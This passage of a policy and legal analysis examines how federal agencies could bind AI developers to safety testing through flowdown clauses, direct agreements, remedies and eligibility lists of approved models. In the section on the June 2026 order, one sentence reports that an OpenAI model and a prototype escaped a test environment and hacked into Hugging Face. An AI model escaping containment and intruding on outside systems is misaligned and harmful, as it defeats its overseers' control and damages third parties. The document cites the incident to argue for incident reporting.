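The main exception to privity lets an outsider enforce a contract if the parties intended to give it that right. Benefiting from the contract is not enough. In *Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011), the Supreme Court refused to let a county sue drug makers under their pricing agreements with the federal government, even though the county's clinics were entitled to the lower prices.

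State law would probably govern a licence between a host and a developer, and many developers are in California. California's leading case on when an outsider can enforce a contract is *Goonewardene v. ADP* (2019). An employee tried to enforce her employer's contract with a payroll company. The California Supreme Court held that an outsider can sue only if benefiting the outsider was a "motivating purpose" of the contract, and if allowing the suit fits the contract's objectives and the parties' reasonable expectations. The employee lost because her employer had hired the payroll company to benefit itself. An agency trying to enforce an ordinary model licence would fail for a similar reason. Many commercial licences also state that only the parties may enforce them.

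A flowdown clause improves the government's position, but the subcontract's boilerplate can undo that improvement. BNH-JV's *Government Clauses* (2026), a standard subcontract form, generally defines "Government" and "Contracting Officer" in flowed-down clauses as the prime contractor, with exceptions for matters such as government property and data rights. If an integrator put the illustrative safety clause into such a form, the developer's promise that "the Government may enforce it directly" could become a promise to the integrator, and incident reports meant for the contracting officer could go to the integrator instead.

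Other forms are more helpful. In Rapiscan Systems' *Purchase Terms and Conditions, Supplement 1* (2025), "Government" means "Purchaser or the U.S. Government". General Dynamics Land Systems' form (2026) refers to the seller's obligations "to Buyer and to the Government". A government lawyer could cite that wording as evidence of intent, but the same sentence states its purpose as helping the buyer meet its own obligations, which supports the supplier.

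Even if the licence gives the government a clear right to enforce the conditions, the developer can normally raise any defence that arises from the contract itself, such as the host's failure to pay. This rule comes from the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law. Under the Restatement, the host and developer can also usually cancel the government's right until the government has relied on it, sued on it or accepted it at their request. The licence should therefore forbid changes without the government's consent. An agency that wanted to sue would also have to persuade the Justice Department to bring the case, because the department handles nearly all of the government's litigation.

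### Proving a loss from a missing test

If the untested version works well, the agency may struggle to show what it has lost. A fixed sum for each missing test would avoid the problem, but courts will not enforce a sum that is really a penalty. In *Priebe & Sons v. United States* (1947), a supplier of dried eggs missed the deadline for having them inspected but still delivered them on time. The Supreme Court refused to enforce the fixed damages because the late inspection could not have caused the government any loss.

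If the developer doesn't provide a required safety test, the agency may have to hire an outside tester or pay caseworkers overtime while the assistant is offline. A fixed sum based on a reasonable estimate of those costs is more likely to be enforced than an arbitrary one meant to deter the developer. The agency may also prefer a right to have the test done at the developer's expense, since it wanted the results more than the money.

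### Suspension, termination and the 25% cap

GSA's final clause gives the agency one remedy that requires no proof of breach, the right to suspend use of the model "at any time". Suspension protects claimants from an untested version, but it may not let the agency stop paying. The $4 million order costs about $329,000 every 30 days. If the price is fixed and the order doesn't address payment during a suspension, the integrator could argue that it should receive the full amount because it kept its staff ready. Over the same 30 days, the host would lose about $25,000 in usage fees and the developer would lose only its share of that, so suspension puts little pressure on the developer, even though it is the firm that skipped the test.

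The agency can also terminate the order. Under FAR 52.212-4, it may terminate for cause if the contractor fails to comply with the contract, and the purchasing rules have long allowed it to charge the contractor the extra cost of buying a replacement. Without a breach, it can terminate for its own convenience, but must pay for the work done and reasonable costs resulting from the termination. If it ended the order halfway through, it might owe about $2 million plus those costs.

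After a termination for cause, GSA's clause makes the contractor liable for decommissioning costs, which would include disconnecting the assistant from the case system and recovering the agency's data. GSA capped this liability at 25% of the affected task or delivery order, according to Will. The March draft had no cap, as Crowell & Moring note. The benefits agency could recover at most 0.25 × $4 million = $1 million. If decommissioning costs $180,000, it recovers $180,000.

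A skipped safety test may not make the integrator liable for these costs. According to Crowell & Moring, the contractor owed them under the June draft only if it failed to fix a breach of the "Unbiased AI Principles" after specific written notice and the contracting officer then terminated for cause. The government also had to disclose enough information for the contractor to understand the problem. GSA has since removed the list of principles from the clause, so an officer should check which breaches make the contractor liable under the final text.

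The 2025 executive order behind this remedy supports a broad reading, because it makes vendors pay for decommissioning when "noncompliance with the contract" continues after a reasonable time to fix it. A contractor would argue that the remedy applies only to the clause about data and truthful outputs, not to a safety condition the agency added separately. The simplest solution is for the task order to list a missing safety test as a ground for charging decommissioning costs. The task order should also state whether the 25% cap covers the extra cost of a replacement, since the integrator will want one cap on everything it owes.

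GSA may also remove products from its Schedule contracts under its new supply-chain-risk clause. According to a GSA flyer (2026), it may remove a product temporarily during an investigation, and its contracting officers may remove specific products if nobody can mitigate the risk. Removal would affect the developer's sales to many agencies at once. But a skipped test would not necessarily count as a supply-chain risk.

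### Four ways to create a direct link

The cleanest solution is a short agreement between the government and the developer, in which the developer promises the tests, the framework and the incident reports. The agency would keep buying through the integrator. GSA's 2025 deal with Anthropic had a similar structure, with orders placed through Carahsoft, but its published terms covered price and access, not safety. CAISI's testing agreements are another precedent, but they are voluntary. A single benefits agency has little to offer a developer that earns only a share of $300,000, and the developer would not want to negotiate separately with dozens of agencies. GSA could sign one agreement for all of them and offer access to its discounted programme in return.

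**A developer guarantee attached to the reseller's offer** would use paperwork that resellers already know. GSA has long asked resellers on its Schedule for a letter in which the manufacturer commits to supply the product. A developer could add its safety promises to that letter, address it to the government, and sign it in return for being included in the offer. The Energy Department goes further and obtains performance guarantees from the parent companies of newly formed firms that run its laboratories. Unlike a parent company, however, a developer does not control the firm making the offer, so it would probably agree to guarantee its own tests but not the reseller's performance.

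**Named beneficiary rights** need only a few sentences, but they must be in the licence between the host and the developer. The Pentagon already uses such rights to protect contractors that report cyber incidents (DFARS 252.204-7009). Developers will resist them because one government order could change a licence that covers all the host's customers.

**Buying the model directly, and hosting and integration separately,** gives the agency ordinary contract remedies against the developer. The planned HHS award to Anthropic would create a direct contract of this kind. Small firms can also sign directly, as the Maryland company in Konkel's report did for a term that runs to September 2028. Usage-based prices make it easier to buy the model on its own, and Robles (2026) reports in *GSA unveils new, token-based OneGov discount with OpenAI* that OpenAI moved its OneGov offer from a flat fee to usage-based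 prices. The developer will probably object least to this arrangement, though it may still refuse the safety terms. A closed-weight model can run on a separately chosen host only if the developer agrees.

If the agency buys the parts separately, it becomes responsible for making them work together. If the assistant fails, the integrator can blame the model the agency supplied. The decommissioning cap is also lower. If the model order is worth $300,000 and is the only affected order, the agency can recover at most $75,000 under GSA's clause, compared with $1 million when the integrator supplies everything.

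| Arrangement | Main cost to the agency | Likely resistance from the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Short agreement | Negotiation, unless GSA does it once for everyone | Moderate for one government-wide agreement, high for many |
| Guarantee with the offer | Fewer bidders, if some developers refuse to sign | Moderate, if it covers only the developer's own duties |
| Named beneficiary rights | Little drafting, but the host must reopen its licence | High |
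| Direct purchase | More contracts to manage, and responsibility for making the parts work together | Low for the sale, uncertain for the safety terms |

The illustrative safety clause already requires a signed promise that the government can enforce, which the developer could give in a short agreement or a guarantee. Its paragraph on remedies, again not agency text, could read:

> (m) Remedies. (1) The Contractor must not put a Covered Model version into service without the Model Developer's test evidence, unless the Contracting Officer agrees in writing. (2) If the Government suspends a version because that evidence is missing or false, then during the suspension it does not pay for services that depend on the version. (3) If the evidence is still missing 30 days after written notice, the Government may terminate the order for cause. The Model Developer must then pay reasonable decommissioning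 costs, up to 25% of the order, and its signed promise must include this duty. (4) In every Subcontract, "Government" in this clause means the United States. No firm may cancel or change the Government's right to enforce the Model Developer's promise without the Contracting Officer's written consent.

The developer would probably object to paragraph (3), because it could owe up to $1 million on an order that earns it less than $300,000. The agency could lower the limit to a multiple of the developer's fees. The integrator would object to losing payment for a failure it did not cause, and might raise its price or ask for a second approved model it could switch to. If the benefits agency had approved a second model before award, it could suspend the untested version and its caseworkers would still have an assistant.

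## Listing eligible models instead of binding developers by contract

An agency could avoid most of the trouble with flowdown by restricting which models it buys. Under an eligibility list, an official body tests models, and agencies may use only those that pass. The benefits agency's task order would then need only one term about the developer, requiring the integrator to use a listed model. The integrator could comply without asking the host to renegotiate its licence. A developer that wanted federal customers would have to get its model onto the list, whether it sold directly or through a reseller, a cloud host or an integrator.

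With a list of eligible models, the FAR's limits on passing clauses to commercial suppliers would matter much less, because the requirement to deliver a listed product is a term of the prime contract and subcontracts need not repeat it. The government has long controlled purchases this way, by listing products that agencies may buy and by banning others.

### Precedents for lists and bans

| Precedent | What officials list | Who tests | What happens after an update |
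|---|---|---|---|
| FIPS 140 | Approved encryption modules, by version | Accredited laboratories, whose reports the government reviews | The vendor must get the certificate updated or apply again |
| Blue UAS | Approved drones and drone parts | The Defense Department and, more recently, outside assessors | A changed configuration may need a new review |
| Section 889 | Banned makers of telecoms and video equipment | Nobody | The ban still applies |
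| Supply-chain exclusion orders | Banned firms or products | Nobody, though officials assess the risk | The ban applies until officials lift it |

FIPS 140, the federal standard for cryptographic modules, is the closest precedent for a list of AI models. A module is the hardware or software that encrypts data, and agencies must use validated modules when they encrypt sensitive unclassified information. The module's maker hires a laboratory to test it, and a programme run by NIST and its Canadian counterpart then reviews the results and issues a certificate. Agencies can buy products containing the module from any seller, and the maker doesn't have to sign anything with them.

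The main weakness is delay. Lawlor (2025) told a conference on the OpenSSL encryption library that a basic validation takes about a year, although testing takes only two to four months of that. The queue was once much worse. The consultancy Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP’s FIPS 140 Queue* reports that only 19 modules had completed validation under the current version of the standard by early 2024, about two years after reviews began. The programme responded with interim certificates. These lasted two years instead of five and gave less assurance because reviewers checked submissions less rigorously, according to atsec's *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation* (2024).

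The backlog has since shrunk. NIST's *Modules In Process List* had 181 entries on 30 November 2026, down from 244 in late July, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026). Only 13 modules were waiting for review to start, and nine of them had joined the queue since late October. But some cases still take years. An encryption module for Ubuntu 22.04, a version of Linux, was awaiting review in September 2023 and was still in process more than three years later. The government may not have caused all of that delay, since a case can also wait for the vendor or laboratory to reply.

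Passing a technical test doesn't make a supplier acceptable in other ways. The November list includes modules from Hikvision, a Chinese firm whose video equipment is banned under section 889, and from Alibaba, which the Pentagon classifies as a Chinese military company. An AI list based on safety tests would likewise need separate rules on ownership.

Section 889 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019 bans certain equipment from Hikvision, Huawei, ZTE and other Chinese firms, whoever sells it. The ban does not need those firms' consent. Each bidder states whether its offer includes the equipment. Under the Pentagon's stricter version of the rule, a contracting officer may rely on the answer "does not" unless there is a reason to doubt it, according to the Office of the Assistant Secretary of War. A bidder such as an integrator still needs information from its suppliers to know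 what is inside its products, so the government-wide ban has its own flowdown clause.

Exclusion orders use the same method but require more procedure. Under a 2018 law, the Secretaries of Homeland Security and Defense and the Director of National Intelligence can order agencies to exclude a firm or product. They must normally notify the firm and consider its response. The firm can challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington.

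### Attestations from the software's producer

For just over three years, the government also required software producers to attest to the security of their own development practices, even if those producers sold only through other firms. OMB's *Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain* (M-22-18, 2022) required agencies to get a signed statement from a program's producer before using the program. The producer had to attest that it followed the government's secure development practices. One statement could cover a whole product line and serve every agency. A producer that could not attest to a practice could instead explain how it was reducing the risk and submit a plan to fix the gap. Agencies needed a new statement for each major version change, such as from 2.5 to 3.0, and could require an outside assessment of critical products.

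OMB's *Update to Memorandum M-22-18* (2023) limited this requirement to producers of finished products, so agencies did not have to collect statements from the makers of components. OMB reasoned that the producer was in the best position to ensure the finished product's security. In the caseworkers' assistant, the integrator would probably be the producer and the model a component, so the agency would not have had to collect a statement from the model's developer. An agency would have had to collect one from a developer whose chatbot it bought through a reseller, because the chatbot is the finished product.

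OMB's reasoning was fair for ordinary software, because a producer can inspect, isolate or replace a faulty component. An integrator cannot inspect a closed-weight model in the same way or repeat the tests done before its release. An AI version of the rule would have to require a statement from the model's developer as well as the application's producer.

OMB Director Russell Vought withdrew both memoranda on 23 January 2026. OMB's *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026) criticised M-22-18 for "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes" that put compliance ahead of real investment in security. Vought also wrote that M-22-18 had diverted agencies from developing requirements suited to their own risks and had ignored insecure hardware. Agencies may still use the attestation form but no longer have to.

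The first criticism matters for AI too, because a producer's statement about itself is weak evidence and collecting thousands of them can become paperwork for its own sake. Listing perhaps a few dozen frontier models, each supported by test results, would be a much smaller task. The second criticism is harder to answer, because Vought's approach lets each agency decide what assurance it needs, while an eligibility list sets the same minimum for all of them. The withdrawal also shows how easily a later administration could end a list that rested only on an OMB memorandum.

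### Lists and bans for AI models

There seems to be no public list of AI models that agencies may buy on the basis of passing frontier-safety tests. The government has done more to ban models. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to keep models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, off its systems. The No Adversarial AI Act, a bill introduced in 2025, would require officials to publish a list of AI from foreign adversaries that agencies could not normally buy or use. A company could get off the list by showing that it is not controlled by a foreign adversary.

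These bans depend on who made a model, so a model they allow may still be unsafe. They are also hard to apply to derivatives. In its comments on GSA's June draft, BSA pointed out that developers routinely fine-tune open models or distil them (train smaller models to imitate them), and that standard documentation often doesn't mention the original model. BSA was arguing against restrictions on foreign components, but its point also applies to a ban on a named model, because an integrator may not know that a model with an American name was derived from a banned one.

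FedRAMP's priority track for AI gives chat services a faster security review but does not test how their models behave. GSA's USAi platform is closer to an eligibility list, since agencies can use only the models GSA offers there. In March 2026, CAISI agreed to support GSA's evaluations for the platform, according to Tillipman. But in February, GSA had removed Anthropic's models from USAi because of the president's order, not because they had failed a test.

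The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would go further than a purchasing list. It would bar developers from deploying the most advanced systems unless they took part in an Energy Department testing programme. The restriction would apply whoever the customer was, so agencies would benefit without changing their contracts. There seems to be no bill to create a federal purchasing list of models that have passed safety tests.

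### The June 2026 order and the access regime

The June 2026 executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) created a label that an agency might mistake for an approval. Under the order, officials develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are powerful enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers can ask for this decision, give the government early access to a covered model, and work with officials to choose the trusted partners that get the model before the public does.

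Tillipman calls the designation a risk label, not a seal of approval. Coverage depends on capability, so a very capable model with excellent safeguards would be covered, and a weak one with no safeguards might not be. The benchmark also measures only cyber capabilities, so the designation doesn't measure a model's skill with biological weapons or its tendency to deceive users. An agency that bought only covered models would be selecting for capability, and one that refused to buy them would lose the best tools for finding flaws in its own software. The order directs officials to help agencies get access to covered models where appropriate.

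Outsiders know little about how the system works. The White House said on 3 August that it had finalised the framework, but it did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or a start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The NSA's deputy director would not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, sued to obtain information about the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The Information reported that in early November the administration was still refusing to release any information.

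The order says it does not create mandatory licensing, but the government began controlling releases within days. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its Fable and Mythos models, which returned on 1 July. On 26 June OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

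In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026), a Lawfare analysis from October, Adam Conner treats the result as licensing in practice. He made a fuller case in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), arguing that the controls on Anthropic were an implicit threat to every other developer. The Center is a liberal think tank, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also called the system a de facto approval regime in June.

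The description fits what happened that summer, when two leading developers needed the government's agreement before the public could use their newest models. It is harder to tell whether later releases have needed the same agreement, because the framework is secret. The legal basis for a general permit system is also weak. An article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that the administration could not lawfully create one unless an existing or new statute authorized it.

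Under this regime, a purchasing agency can lose a model without warning, yet it gets no test results or statement of approval that it could use in a contract. Customers had no notice of the original controls on Anthropic, and Commerce's letter lifting those controls set no criteria for reimposing them, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules*.

Release approval also cannot replace later reports from the developer. On 21 July, 13 days after the reported approval, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype had escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face. Whoever runs an eligibility list needs to hear about such incidents and be able to reconsider a model's eligibility.

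### Testing time and the life of a version

Because a list covers specific versions, its usefulness depends on how quickly officials can test them. Suppose testing takes 60 days from release and the developer replaces each version after 90. If the host retires the old version on the day its replacement appears, agencies can use each version for only 30 days, then have no listed version for 60 days while officials test the next one. The caseworkers' assistant would have a listed model only a third of the time.

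Early access and a longer overlap between versions can close the gap. If T is the testing time, A the days of access before release, and O the days for which the old version stays available after its replacement appears, then

gap = T − A − O

or zero if the result is negative. The table assumes that a new version appears every 90 days and needs 60 days of testing.

| Arrangement | Day of listing, counted from release | Listed days per version | Days without a listed version before the next |
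|---|---|---|---|
| No early access and no overlap | 60 | 30 | 60 |
| 30 days' early access | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| 30 days' early access and 30 days' overlap | 30 | 90 | 0 |
| 60 days' overlap only | 60 | 90 | 0 |

Overlap is often easier to get than early access because many hosts already keep old versions available for months. Agency staff would be using a model one generation old, which matters little for drafting benefit letters but could seriously disadvantage a security team facing attackers with newer models.

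The June order's 30 days of access would help if the list's testers could use it. But that access is for the government's cyber assessment, and it comes before release to trusted partners, not necessarily before public release. A year-long process like FIPS 140 works tolerably for encryption modules that stay valid for five years, but it would be useless for a model with a 90-day life.

Officials could shorten repeat tests by checking only what had changed. A much more capable version would still need a full test, and the developer should not decide which versions meet that description. Officials could also list models provisionally, but the interim FIPS certificates show that officials facing a backlog may accept less evidence. They could limit provisional listings to low-risk uses, such as drafts that a person checks.

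An AI list would also need rules for removing models. According to NIST, the FIPS programme's transition rule let agencies keep modules validated under the previous standard in existing systems after 21 September 2026, but not buy them for new ones. The same rule could apply to AI models that were merely outdated. If a model turned out to have a dangerous fault, officials would need the power to order an immediate stop to its use.

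### Changes after listing, favouritism and refusals

An eligibility list covers the model as the developer supplies it. An integrator's instructions, tools or fine-tuning can invalidate the developer's test results, so an unlisted application can't be treated as tested just because it uses a listed model. Listing every application would overwhelm the testers, since each agency may have dozens. It would be more practical to list the model with its conditions, such as the filters that must stay on, and have the contract require the integrator to test its own application.

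A list also gives a few officials great power over competing companies. Conner warns that an administration with secret rules could hold back one developer's model while letting through a model from a rival in which the president's family had invested. That example is hypothetical, but the government was publicly inconsistent in how it treated Anthropic. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* notes that the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk while the Commerce Department kept a testing agreement with it. Anthropic said of the export controls that other available models could already do what worried officials, and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders agreed. A fair list would have to apply the same threshold to all those models.

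Existing law offers bidders some protection. Under 41 U.S.C. § 3311, a civilian agency that requires products to pass a test before award must justify the requirement in writing, specify what a product has to satisfy, and give potential bidders a prompt chance to qualify. It must also tell those who fail why. A bidder that is not on the list may still compete if it can show before award that its product meets the standard. An agency that turned the NSA's classified benchmark into a pass/fail condition would have trouble meeting these requirements.

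Under Tillipman's proposal, the government would make the testing standard public but keep the test questions secret. It would publish a common method, accredit outside assessors, and put classified threat details in a confidential annex. CAISI would be responsible for the public standard, and the NSA would contribute to it. An eligibility list would also need a testing deadline, so that officials could not exclude a developer by leaving its application in the queue. Developers would need a way to appeal to someone outside the testing office.

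A developer may still decline to apply. One that earns $50 million a year from federal sales would probably apply if the tests cost it $2 million. But if early access also delayed each worldwide release by 30 days, at a cost of $1 million a day, two releases a year would cost it $60 million, and it would do better to give up its federal customers. The testers can shorten the delay by working while the developer runs its own final checks. If the developer still refuses, an agency that depends on its model needs either a waiver or time to switch. Waivers should be public and short, like the single one-year waiver that the Pentagon's telecoms rule allows, because a list with permanent exceptions for the most popular models would put little pressure on their developers.

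An open-weight developer may never apply to have its model listed because it has nothing to sell. A host or integrator could apply instead and pay for testing, much as M-22-18 accepted outside assessments of open-source software. A list works better here than a flowdown clause, which would require an agreement with the developer where none exists.

### The list and the flowdown clause compared

| Duty | Eligibility list | Flowdown clause | Better choice |
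|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Officials see the results before any agency can buy | The developer promises the test, if it agrees to sign | List |
| Following a safety framework | A check at listing, which can go out of date | A continuing promise | Promise made as a condition of listing |
| Notice of a new version | The developer must apply to keep its federal sales | Each firm tells the next | List, with notice from the integrator about its own system |
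| Incident reports | None, unless listing requires them | Direct reports, if the developer signs | Promise made as a condition of listing |
| Tests of the finished application | None | The integrator promises them | Contract with the integrator |
| Monitoring for misuse | None | The contract names the firm or office responsible | Contract |
| Response to a skipped test | Removal, which affects all federal sales | Suspension, termination and perhaps damages | Both |

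A list is best for facts about the model that are the same for every buyer. One test can then serve hundreds of agencies, and a small integrator needs no bargaining power over the developer. The agency's existing contract with the integrator is better for anything that depends on the agency's own system, because the integrator controls that system.

Neither method handles the developer's continuing duties well, because a test result doesn't commit the developer to future conduct and a flowdown clause may never reach the developer. The government could solve this by listing a model only if its developer signs a short government-wide agreement, one of the direct links described in the previous section, to follow its safety framework, report serious incidents and warn of new versions. A developer that refused would lose access to the whole federal market, which is a stronger incentive than GSA's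 discounts alone.

With such a list in place, the illustrative safety clause could be much shorter for most orders. A final paragraph, which again is not agency text, could connect the two:

> (n) Eligible models. (1) The Contractor must use only Covered Model versions on the eligibility list named in the schedule, and must follow the conditions of each listing. (2) If the Model Developer has signed a listing agreement with the Government that contains the duties in paragraphs (c) and (l), the Contractor need not obtain the signed promise in paragraph (d) or pass this clause down to the Model Developer. (3) If a version leaves the list, the Contractor must stop using it by the date in the removal notice. (4) Listing does not replace the tests of the complete application in paragraph (j).

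The benefits agency cannot use this paragraph yet because there is no list to name. It could come close by asking bidders to choose a model whose developer has published results from CAISI or another outside tester, and rating those bids higher. If GSA later created a list for all agencies, the benefits agency could add the paragraph when it next put the work out for bids.
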